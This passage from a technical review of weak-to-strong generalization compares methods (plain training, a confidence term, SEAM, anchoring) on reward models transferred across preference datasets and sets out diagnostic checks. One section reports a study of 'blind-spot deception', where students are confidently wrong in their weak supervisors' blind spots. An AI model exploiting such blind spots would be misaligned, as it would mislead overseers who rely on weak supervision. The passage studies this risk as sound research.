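This result also weakens a pattern from the helpfulness data, where the confidence term helped when the ceiling was more than 4 points ahead of the plain student. With Qwen trained on Anthropic Harmless, the ceiling was ahead of the plain student by 3.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 4.2 on RAIL, but the term lowered accuracy on both. The confidence term may not recover accuracy even when a large gap leaves some to recover.

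SEAM's results varied most. It raised source accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF by 7.94 points for Llama and 3.36 for Qwen, its only source gains on any of the six datasets. On Anthropic Harmless, however, the Qwen students scored between 55% and 57% whichever dataset they trained on, about what always choosing the shorter response would score.

As on the helpfulness data, SEAM's accuracy depended little on the source. Changing the source moved accuracy on a given test set by an average of 2.3 points with SEAM, compared with 7.1 with plain training. This is further evidence that SEAM's labels mostly reflect the strong model's own judgement, which seems to agree well with the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and poorly with those in Anthropic Harmless.

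Le and colleagues also tried weight interpolation, a simple control, on Llama trained on RAIL. Keeping 75% of the weight change had improved transfer from HelpSteer3, but here it gave lower accuracy than plain training did, both on RAIL and on the two target datasets. Keeping 25% left the student 31 points below its supervisor on RAIL.

### How often students fall below their supervisors

The next table counts cases of negative transfer, where a student does worse than its weak supervisor on the target, across all 24 combinations of models, source and target. The last two columns count the losses that are statistically significant, first at the usual 5% level (about 2 standard errors) and then at a stricter level that corrects for making 24 comparisons (about 3 standard errors).

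| Method | Helpfulness (of 12) | Harmlessness (of 12) | Total (of 24) | Beyond ordinary standard | Beyond stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence term | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SEAM | 4 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Anchored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard errors here use the accuracy on each test. This matters most for RAIL, where the earlier threshold of 1.9 points assumed an accuracy near 89%. For a model that scores about 80% on RAIL, the threshold is about 2.5 points.

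The plain student scores below its supervisor in one case, by 0.04 points, or a single test pair. The student trained with the confidence term scores below its supervisor in five cases, but none of these losses is clearly different from zero. The largest, 1.72 points, is 21 of PKU-SafeRLHF's 1,222 pairs. Three of the four harmlessness losses have Anthropic Harmless as the source. The confidence term often removes the modest gain that plain training would have given, but the losses are too small to establish that it makes students worse than their supervisors.

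Anchoring's only loss, 2.61 points, passes the ordinary standard. It occurred when Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The plain student and the student with the confidence term also lost their only helpfulness comparisons on this transfer. Counting losses would rank plain training and anchoring equally, although anchoring has a higher average gain and a much larger loss.

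Five of SEAM's six losses, from 4.74 to 10.79 points, meet the stricter standard. SEAM students may disagree with their supervisors more often than the usual rule assumes, which would make the true standard errors larger. But these five losses would still meet the ordinary standard if the student and supervisor had been tested on separate samples. The sixth loss, 2.67 points on RAIL, would not, and neither would anchoring's loss.

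These calculations don't account for random variation between training runs. All the RAIL accuracies, like nearly all the HelpSteer3 ones, correspond to whole numbers of correct pairs, so they too may come from single runs. Repeating the training could change the sign of several of the smaller results.

### A ceiling that other models exceed

PKU-SafeRLHF has a strange property in these experiments. The table gives accuracy on its test set for models trained on three different sets of gold labels.

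| Source of gold labels | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 1.7 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 89.28% | 87.97% | 88.05% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 90.75% | 92.64% | 87.97% | 93.21% |
| RAIL | 93.62% | 96.48% | 91.24% | 95.34% |

On Anthropic Harmless and RAIL, models did best when they had trained on the dataset they were tested on, as we would expect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, every model did worst, or tied for worst, after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor trained on RAIL even beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama ceiling trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 4.3 points.

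That lead is 53 test pairs, far more than sampling error would produce. The amount of data cannot explain it either, because the RAIL supervisor was trained on 3,931 pairs and the PKU-SafeRLHF supervisor on 13,437.

Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's gold labels also did worst on the other two harmlessness tests. This suggests a problem with its training pairs rather than its test pairs, though it does not show what the problem is. Students trained on SEAM's labels instead of the usual weak labels beat the ceiling by 4.6 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, which also suggests a problem with the training pairs. Le and colleagues do not discuss the anomaly, and its cause is unknown.

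A simple check would be to run the RAIL-trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF's training pairs. If they agreed with the gold labels much less often there than on the test set, the training and test labels would differ in some way. If they agreed equally often, the problem would more likely be in how the models train on that dataset.

The strong ceiling is the performance of one strong model trained in one way on one set of labels, so it is not an upper limit on what that model can do. On PKU-SafeRLHF, all eight weak-to-strong students beat their ceilings, so a PGR above 100% there may reflect a poor ceiling as much as a good student. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy after training on RAIL shows that it had at least another 7.2 points to gain.

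The anomaly also affects two of the averages that Le and colleagues report:

- They estimate that a strong model trained on another dataset's gold labels scores 5.22 points below one trained on the target's own gold labels. Without the four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, where this difference is negative, the average rises to 7.4 points. The anomaly therefore makes transfer look easier than it was on the other datasets.
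- Anchored students beat their ceilings on the source by an average of 0.11 points. Without the two PKU-SafeRLHF runs, the ceilings would be ahead by 0.29.

### Learning harmlessness from a helpfulness supervisor

All the harmlessness supervisors above learned from harmlessness labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon and colleagues instead trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, then used it to label harmlessness comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter student. The distribution shift is therefore between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels.

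The student here is an assistant rather than a reward model, and was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses preference pairs to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model for the student. For each of 1,000 harmlessness prompts, GPT-4o then picked the more harmless of two replies, one from the trained student and one from the same model before this training.

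Jeon and colleagues changed the ordinary DPO loss to include RAVEN's weights for the supervisors. In their version, how much each response counts depends on the supervisors' weighted probability that it is the better one.

| Training | Win rate, helpfulness supervisor | Win rate, harmlessness supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Plain | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 62.7% | 61.4% |
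| RAVEN | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| Strong ceiling | 67.0% | 67.0% |

With the helpfulness supervisors, RAVEN recovered 59% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, against 22% for plain training, a lead of 2.7 points in win rate. The results for these runs include no measure of spread, but the standard error of a 60% win rate on 1,000 prompts is about 1.5 points. RAVEN's lead over plain training is therefore suggestive but not clear, and its lead of 1.3 points over equal weights could easily be chance.

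The supervisor and ceiling figures are also identical in both columns. Supervisors trained on different data are unlikely to have the same win rate to two decimal places, so one pair of figures may have been used for both experiments. If so, the PGRs in at least one column use the wrong baseline. The students' win rates do not depend on these figures, and they suggest that a helpfulness supervisor did surprisingly little harm, though that run's larger training set may have hidden some of the damage.

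### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Average accuracy does not show whether a student's mistakes are easy to catch. If the student is slightly unsure, a developer can send the case to a person. A confident mistake is more dangerous, especially when the supervisor is too unsure to contradict it. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measure how often a student is confidently wrong while its supervisor is unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", though they say it is not proof of strategic intent.

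Their models generate text, so confidence has to come from the probabilities of words. For each test pair, they average a model's log-probability per token over each response, subtract the rejected response's average from the preferred one's, and turn the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Call this $c_s$ for the student and $c_w$ for the supervisor. A value below 0.5 means that the model favours the wrong response. The blind-spot share at threshold $\tau$ is

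$$d_\tau=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } c_s<0.5-\tau \text{ and } |c_w-0.5|<\tau}{\text{number of pairs the student gets wrong}}$$

At $\tau=0.25$, the student's value must be below 0.25 and the supervisor's between 0.25 and 0.75. At a value of 0.25, the student on average gives tokens in the worse response about three times the probability of those in the better one.

Osooli and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic Harmless. They compared four pipelines. They trained the supervisor on human preferences with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to produce the preferred responses, or RLHF. They then trained the student on the supervisor's labels with either SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but uses a model's preferences.

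The last column of the table also includes errors where the supervisor was confidently wrong, so subtracting the blind-spot share from it shows how often both models made the same confident mistake.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Student's errors (of 5,000) | Blind-spot share | Including shared confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 2,494 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 2,513 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
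| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 2,498 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,339 | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| Anthropic Harmless | SFT → SFT | 2,491 | 2.3% | 13.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | SFT → RLAIF | 2,802 | 16.2% | 23.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | RLHF → SFT | 2,500 | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic Harmless | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,722 | 7.3% | 30.0% |

The worst case is on PKU-SafeRLHF, with a supervisor trained with RLHF and a student trained with RLAIF. Nearly half of the student's errors were confident mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots, and another 2.9% were confident mistakes that the supervisor shared. With the same pipeline on Anthropic Harmless, 7.3% of the student's errors were confident mistakes in blind spots and 22.7% were confident mistakes that the supervisor shared. Copying the supervisor could therefore explain many of the student's confident errors on Anthropic Harmless, but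 few on PKU-SafeRLHF.

On both datasets, RLAIF students had more blind-spot errors than SFT students with the same kind of supervisor. The worse supervisor for RLAIF students differed between the datasets, but the worst pipeline on each dataset was the same at every threshold Osooli and colleagues tried. Two datasets and one pair of models are not enough to recommend one way of training the supervisor.

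A more serious limitation is that the students got between 47% and 56% of the pairs wrong, so by this measure they were no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities of two responses seems to be a poor way to measure a model's preferences, since even a 1-billion-parameter reward model gets 70% to 86% of similar pairs right. With about half of all pairs counted as errors, the blind-spot share may largely reflect how extreme the student's probabilities are, rather than how it handles difficult safety questions.

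Osooli and colleagues found that blind-spot errors were most common in settings where the student's confidence varied most across repeated rounds of labelling by the supervisor. The rank correlation was 0.93 across the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme setting. They suggest using this variance as an early warning, but they did not test whether acting on it reduces errors.

Some of the printed figures also contradict each other. For the worst pipeline on PKU-SafeRLHF, the student's confidence over the test pairs has a reported mean of 0.502 and standard deviation of 0.117. But 462 of the 5,000 pairs have a confidence below 0.10, which alone would require a standard deviation above 0.12.

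The paper's theory gives a different kind of guarantee from the misfit bound of Charikar and colleagues. It limits the student's error to

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{supervisor's error}}+\sqrt{\text{disagreement}}\right)^2$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, this limit is 0.45, whereas the earlier bound was 0.15. The new limit needs no assumption about which functions the student can represent. But because it allows for every disagreement making the student worse, it cannot show that a student has improved on its supervisor.

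Neither model was tested under distribution shift in these experiments. Applying the blind-spot measure to reward models on an unfamiliar target distribution would be more informative about transfer, and would require only the two models' scores and the gold labels for the test pairs.

### Properties other than accuracy

Before these larger studies, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used the small version of GPT-2 to teach the medium version to recognise unsafe prompts. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, so PGR was 18%. In a separate writing test, the average toxicity score fell from 0.259 for the supervisor to 0.222 for the student, against 0.200 for the ceiling. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373 for this test, but that is the share of the gap that remained, and the paper's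 own formula gives 0.627. Neither task tested transfer to another dataset.

A deployed model also needs properties that a single accuracy score does not measure. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four of them with models from the Pythia family, in which a supervisor with 14 million parameters labelled data for a student with 410 million:

- For fairness, the models predicted people's incomes from census data, and the measure was the difference between the rates at which they predicted high incomes for men and women.
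- For robustness to distribution shift, they judged the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- For adversarial robustness, they faced text with small changes designed to cause mistakes.
- For privacy, the test was how much of their training emails an attacker could extract.

Each property has a matching training method. For fairness, a penalty discourages predictions that vary with sex. For the two kinds of robustness, training adds random noise to the word representations or includes altered examples. For privacy, training limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the updates. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared applying these methods to neither model, to the supervisor only, and to both. "Yes" in the table means that the student did better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling.

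| Extra training | Fairness | Changed style | Adversarial text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Robustness to changed style was the only property that passed from supervisor to student in all three cases. When only the supervisor had the extra training, the supervisor scored 72% on the rewritten sentences and the student scored 75%. This is consistent with the reward-model results, where a larger model usually still outperformed its supervisor on unfamiliar data.

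A student can improve and still have a "no" in the table. Extra training raised the supervisor's accuracy on adversarial text from 71% to 78%. The student also improved when it learned from that supervisor's labels, but it overtook the supervisor only when it had the extra training too. For fairness and adversarial robustness, the extra training improved results by up to 3 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than 1.5 points.

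The pattern mostly held for larger students, including one with 6.9 billion parameters. The exception was adversarial robustness, where students with 410 million and 1 billion parameters did not surpass a supervisor with 70 million, even when both supervisor and student had the extra training.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried the confidence term. With extra training for both models, it improved fairness and adversarial robustness beyond what the weak labels alone achieved. But it worked best at low weights and did worse as the weight rose towards 1. They used weights between 0.1 and 0.3, well below the 0.5 to 0.75 that Burns and colleagues used, so copying the original settings could lose the benefit.

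Privacy did not carry over from the supervisor to the student in any case. With no extra training, the attack extracted 18% of the tested text from the supervisor and 45% from the student. Training the supervisor for privacy lowered its rate to 14% but lowered the student's only to 44%. Training both models for privacy lowered the student's rate to 26%, still well above the supervisor's.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured what each model had memorised from its own training data. The supervisor's privacy protection covered only the emails it was trained on. The student was trained on a separate set and, because it was larger, could memorise more of it. The supervisor's labels can teach the student to prefer safer responses, but they cannot limit what the student memorises while learning from them, so a developer who needs a private student has to protect the student's own training.

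## Finding the cause of negative transfer

A student may score below its weak supervisor on a target because the weak labels were poor, or because the source and target reward different things. Better labels would not fix a mismatch between the datasets, so it is worth finding the cause before changing the training method. The drop in score should also be larger than sampling error, which is about 3 points on HelpSteer3 and 2 on the other test sets for a single comparison.

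The table lists the checks in a sensible order. Training on gold labels comes first because it shows whether the weak labels are worth investigating.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train the strong model on gold source labels and test it on the target | It also fails to beat the supervisor | Mismatch between source and target |
| | It clearly beats the supervisor | The weak labels, or the way the student trained on them |
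| Measure the supervisor's accuracy on the data it labels | Well below its accuracy on its own test set | A shift before the labelling |
| Compare the mix of examples in the supervisor's and student's training data | The mixes differ | Supervisor errors that depend on the kind of example |
| Score the student separately on each kind of example | It fails mainly on one kind | A shortcut, such as preferring longer responses |

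### Train on gold labels first

Most experiments already include a strong ceiling, which is the strong model trained on gold labels, so this check may need only one more test run. If the student was trained with anchoring or another special method, the strong ceiling should be too, so that only the labels differ.

Le and colleagues use the ceiling to split a student's shortfall on the target into two parts. In the notation used earlier, $A_c(T,T)$ is the accuracy of a strong model trained and tested on the target with gold labels, and $A_c(S,T)$ is the accuracy of one trained on the source's gold labels and tested on the target. The split is

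$$\underbrace{A_c(T,T)-A_m(S,T)}_{\text{target gap}}=\underbrace{A_c(T,T)-A_c(S,T)}_{\text{dataset mismatch}}+\underbrace{A_c(S,T)-A_m(S,T)}_{\text{weak-label loss}}$$

Dataset mismatch is the drop in performance from training on gold labels from a different dataset. Weak-label loss is the further drop from replacing those gold labels with weak ones. The table gives averages over all 24 transfers, in percentage points.

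| Method | Target gap | Dataset mismatch | Weak-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence term | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| Anchored | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

On average, about four-fifths of the plain student's gap would remain even with gold labels for the source, but the results vary a lot between transfers. Plain training's weak-label loss is above 3 points in only five transfers, which account for more than four-fifths of the net total. In nine transfers it is negative, meaning the student trained on weak labels did better on the target than the model trained on gold labels. Mismatch averages 8.4 points on the helpfulness data but only 2.0 on the harmlessness data, where the odd results on PKU-SafeRLHF lower the average.

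The target gap compares the student with a strong model trained on the target, whereas negative transfer is a comparison with the weak supervisor. The ceiling can help to explain that too:

$$\text{target gain}=\bigl[A_c(S,T)-A_w(S,T)\bigr]-\bigl[A_c(S,T)-A_m(S,T)\bigr]$$

The student's target gain is the gain that gold labels would have given, minus the weak-label loss. If gold labels would have given a gain of 5 points and the student is 1 point below its supervisor, the weak-label loss is 6 points and the weak labels are worth investigating. If gold labels would have given no gain, even weak labels as good as the gold ones would not lift the student above its supervisor. The gold-trained model fell below the supervisor in only one of Le and colleagues' 24 transfers, where Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful.

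### Qwen from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful

The table shows how Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 did on Anthropic Helpful. It includes several of the simpler ways to limit fine-tuning.

| Training on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Compared with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 59.43% | |
| Strong model, gold labels | 58.40% | −1.03 |
| Plain student | 59.39% | −0.04 |
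| Confidence term | 57.85% | −1.58 |
| Anchored, λ = 0.0001 | 56.82% | −2.61 |
| Anchored, λ = 0.01 | 54.31% | −5.12 |
| Anchored at the middle layers | 55.43% | −4.00 |
| Early stopping | 56.26% | −3.17 |
| Lower-rank LoRA | 55.71% | −3.72 |
| Weight interpolation, keeping 75% of the change | 55.43% | −4.00 |
| SEAM | 67.63% | +8.20 |

The gold-trained model's one-point deficit is within sampling error, so the model may not be worse than its supervisor. But the larger model gained no visible advantage from gold labels and scored 0.99 points below the plain student. Weak labels are therefore not the main cause of the failure. A strong Qwen model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels scores 71.31%, which puts the mismatch at 12.91 points, more than the plain student's total gap of 11.92 points.

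Llama's mismatch on the same two datasets is similar, at 11.66 points, but plain training also has a weak-label loss of 6.56 points. Adding either the confidence term or anchoring eliminated that loss, so changing the training method was worthwhile for Llama. Qwen had no weak-label loss to recover.

Damage to Qwen's pretrained features is also an unlikely explanation. If fine-tuning had damaged features needed for Anthropic Helpful, limiting the fine-tuning should have helped. Instead, all six attempts to limit it reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 5.1 points compared with plain training, and the strongest anchoring penalty reduced it most. Le and colleagues measured drift and ran probes only on Llama, so those results cannot show what happened inside Qwen.

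Always choosing the longer response would be right on about 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. Of the models in the table, including the supervisor, only the SEAM student clearly beats that rule. There is little evidence that Qwen learned anything from HelpSteer3's labels that is more useful on Anthropic Helpful than a preference for longer responses.

SEAM's student trained on the same HelpSteer3 prompts and responses as the gold-trained model, but with different labels, and scored 9.2 points higher. The strong Qwen model can therefore learn to judge Anthropic Helpful's conversations reasonably well, even when it trains on HelpSteer3's long, technical responses. This suggests that HelpSteer3's labels are the most likely cause of the negative transfer. Its annotators may have rewarded qualities that mattered less to Anthropic's crowdworkers, such as factual accuracy.

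However, SEAM's success does not prove that the annotators' standards differ. The strong model's reasoning shapes SEAM's labels, and the student scored about the same on Anthropic Helpful whichever dataset it trained on, so its score may reflect what Qwen already knew about helpfulness. Anthropic released its dataset in 2022, so Qwen may have seen some of it in pretraining. HelpSteer3's gold labels could also have taught the model a shortcut that works only on that dataset, which would produce the same pattern even if the annotators' standards were the same.

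SEAM is not a general remedy either, since the same student fell 11.6 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3. Changing the training data would probably improve a reward model for Anthropic Helpful more than SEAM would. The plain Qwen student reached 63.46% after training on UltraFeedback, and even the small supervisor reached 71.05% after training on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels.

### Check the supervisor on the data it labels

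If the gold-trained model transfers well but the student does not, the next step is to examine the weak labels. A supervisor's accuracy on its own test set is weak evidence of how accurate its labels are if the student's training data come from a different distribution.

Comparing the supervisor's labels with gold labels on a sample of the student's training data gives an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy on that data. With 400 gold labels and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the sample would usually reveal a fall of 6 points or more but could easily miss a smaller one.

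The image experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* show how much this accuracy can matter. With the standard AlexNet supervisor, Jeon and colleagues' plain student beat its supervisor on all 12 kinds of corruption where more than 11% of the labels were correct. It did worse than its supervisor on six of the seven kinds where fewer were correct. AlexNet was right on 56% of clean photographs, so checking its labels on the corrupted ones would have exposed the drop in accuracy.

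There is no fixed label accuracy below which training does harm. With retrained AlexNet supervisors, the student lost accuracy on images with elastic distortion, where 38% of the labels were correct, but gained slightly on one kind of blur, where only 9% were correct. Low label accuracy is a reason to suspect a shift before the labelling, but a comparison with gold-label training is still needed to show how much the labels reduce the student's accuracy.

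Comparing the inputs alone can miss this kind of shift. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the term "supervision drift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and weak labels. In its gene expression case study, models trained in one setting still made moderately useful predictions for a different cell line, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.40. One model's correlation fell to 0.06 when it was tested on a different time point in the experiment. For reward models, the equivalent would be a change in how the supervisor's labels relate to the gold labels, even though the kinds of prompts and responses are familiar.

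Highly accurate labels can still be the problem, because students inherit some errors and filter out others. Li and Cai prove that it is impossible to determine from unlabelled data which errors a student has inherited. In one of their examples, the supervisor, student and unlabelled data are identical in two possible worlds, and only the hidden correct answers differ. Training on the weak labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell these worlds apart, but a modest number of gold labels is.

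### Look for spurious correlations

A supervisor can be accurate on average and still make many mistakes on one kind of example. This often happens when the training data contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps predict the answer in those data but is not part of the task. In photographs of cows and camels, most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background. Cows on sand and camels on grass form a minority group on which this shortcut fails.

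Liu, Dong and Lei studied how the size of the minority group affects weak-to-strong training in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (September 2025). Their theory uses three minority shares:

- $\eta_\ell$ is the share in the gold-labelled data that trains the supervisor.
- $\eta_u$ is the share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student.
- $\eta_t$ is the share in the test data.

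In the model, the correct answer depends only on core features, such as the animal's shape. The supervisor and the student both have these features, but their representations combine them with features that indicate the group, and the supervisor's does so in a more complicated way. Each model fits a linear function to its labels by least squares. The supervisor makes mistakes because it has a limited number of noisy gold labels. With unlimited data, it would find the correct rule.

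The theorems are simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weakly labelled data. Apart from a shared constant, the two models' errors are then

$$\text{supervisor's error}=k+M(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2$$

$$\text{student's error}=1+M(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $k$, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation is. $M$ measures how far apart the two groups are in that representation. It is the squared distance between their averages divided by the variance within a group.

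The supervisor's error grows as the test mix moves away from the mix in its training data. The student cannot reproduce errors that depend on the supervisor's group features, so it learns their average effect over its own training data and applies that average to every example. The average is smallest when the student's training data have the same mix as the supervisor's.

Suppose $k$ is 2, $M$ is 20 and the supervisor learned from data with a 40% minority share. The table compares two students on a test set with the same mix as their own training data (the source) and on a balanced target. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's.

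| Minority share in student's data | Test data | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Source | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | Balanced target | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | Source | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 10% | Balanced target | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

Both students have a source gain of 1.0, but only the one whose training mix matched the supervisor's gains on the balanced target. Testing on the source would not reveal the other student's failure to gain on the target, because there the unfamiliar mix lowers the supervisor's performance as much as the student's. Additional weakly labelled data would not help that student, since the formula already assumes that it has plenty.

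In this model, a student with enough weakly labelled data always improves on its supervisor if their training mixes match, whatever the mix in the test data. When the student and supervisor represent the groups similarly, the student also copies some of the supervisor's group-dependent errors, and the gain is usually smaller. The best mix for the student may then differ somewhat from the supervisor's.

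### Results on images, and a remedy

Liu, Dong and Lei tested these predictions on four image datasets in which the background or a person's gender was a misleading clue. They used ten pairs of pretrained models per dataset and trained only the final classification layers.

Raising the minority share in the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy for 36 of the 40 combinations of models and dataset when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from the original unbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced the gain in 32 of the 40. This reduction is surprising because balancing is a standard remedy for spurious correlations, but here it gave the supervisor more examples of the kind it was worst at labelling.

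Their remedy adds another round of training and does not require anyone to know which group an example belongs to:

1. Train the student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Keep the fraction of the training examples on which the student is most confident.
3. Train the student again on those examples and their weak labels, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

The loss is generalised cross-entropy. If the student gives the weak label a probability of $p$, the loss is

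$$L=\frac{1-p^{\,r}}{r}$$

As $r$ approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 0.05, cross-entropy pulls the student's score towards that label with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.12 when $r$ is 0.7. Labels to which the student gives a low probability therefore have much less influence than they would under cross-entropy.

The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with plain training. Mean relative improvements ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the remedy also beat the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. Accuracy on the worst group rose too, even though the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group when the supervisor was biased. Discarding minority examples moved the student's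 training mix closer to the supervisor's, which, according to the theory, should help.

These gains may be harder to obtain in practice. Liu, Dong and Lei searched over several settings for the selected fraction and the loss, and took any validation set they needed from the same balanced pool as the test data. A developer without similar labelled data would have to choose the settings some other way. Liu, Dong and Lei also tested the remedy only on images.

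### Apply the check to preference data

For reward models, a developer must first guess which properties might act as shortcuts. Length is an obvious candidate because it is easy to measure. The developer can then compare the student's accuracy on pairs where annotators preferred the longer response with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A student that does well on one group and badly on the other is probably relying on length.

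Suppose a student is right on 90% of pairs where the longer response is better and 50% of the others. If the longer response is better in 80% of source pairs, the student scores 82% on the source. If the longer response is better in half of target pairs, and the student's accuracy within each group stays the same, it would score 70% on the target, and the change in mix would explain the whole drop. If its accuracy within each group also fell, something else must have changed.

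The length mix differs too little between the two datasets to be the main cause of Qwen's failure. The longer response wins in 56% of HelpSteer3 pairs and 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. Even if a model were right on every pair where the longer response wins and wrong on all the others, or the reverse, this 3-point difference would change its accuracy by only about 3 points. The gold-trained Qwen model's accuracy fell by 20.8 points between the two datasets.

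Liu, Dong and Lei's theory does not explain the failure either. Le and colleagues split one dataset between the supervisor and the student, so the two training mixes should be nearly the same. The theory then predicts a gain on any target that differs only in its mix. Plain students gained on 22 of the 24 targets, consistent with this prediction, though reward models violate most of the theory's assumptions. The theory also assumes that an example has the same correct answer in every dataset. That assumption fails if Anthropic's crowdworkers would have chosen differently from HelpSteer3's annotators on the same pair.

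### Causes that change together

Le and colleagues' datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, and gold-label training measures only the combined effect of these differences. Sorting pairs by length tests one property of the responses, but longer responses may also be more detailed or more accurate, so the result can still have several explanations.

Swapping the labels would help to separate the effect of the labelling rules from that of the text. A strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful could label HelpSteer3's pairs, and a second strong model could train on those labels. If the second model scored close to 71% on Anthropic Helpful, the obstacle would be how people had judged HelpSteer3's prompts and responses, rather than the text itself. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the first model would be labelling unfamiliar data. Having people judge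 the same pairs under both sets of instructions would avoid that problem but cost more.

A test can also hold the responses fixed and change the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, starts with four responses in different styles and creates a prompt for each that makes it the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording alone changes the model's choice. A reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 70% of pairs.

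Running a weak supervisor, its student and a gold-trained model on such a test would show whether the student had become worse at following the request or more sensitive to its wording. It is also plausible that Qwen failed on Anthropic Helpful because two groups of annotators disagree about what makes a response helpful, but the test would not detect this.

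## Whether a method chosen on one dataset works on another

A developer choosing between training methods has to compare them on data with gold labels, then use the one that does best on other data, usually without gold labels to check it. The method therefore has to transfer to the new data, as a trained student does.

In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, a different human-designed method worked best for each kind of task. The confidence loss did best on language benchmarks. Bootstrapping, in which each model trains a slightly larger one until the chain reaches the student, did best in chess, but it gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The best method for reward modelling first fine-tuned the student on the text of the prompts and responses, without using data on which response people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points,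 even when the strong ceiling model received the same extra fine-tuning.

A single method's effect can also vary between similar tasks. When Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss helped the student trained on SciQ but harmed the one trained on BoolQ. EleutherAI's replication found only weak evidence that the loss helps.

### A search by AI agents

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger search for methods and tested whether the results transferred. They gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, trained models and shared findings and code. They had no gold labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

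Wen and colleagues built three tasks, each with two possible answers and two test sets. The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion.

| Task | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better chat response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
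| Judge whether a mathematics solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K problems | Problems from AIME, a school competition |
| Judge whether a program is correct | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. These were plain training, training on only the most confident weak labels, drawing labels from the strong model's own untrained judgements, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

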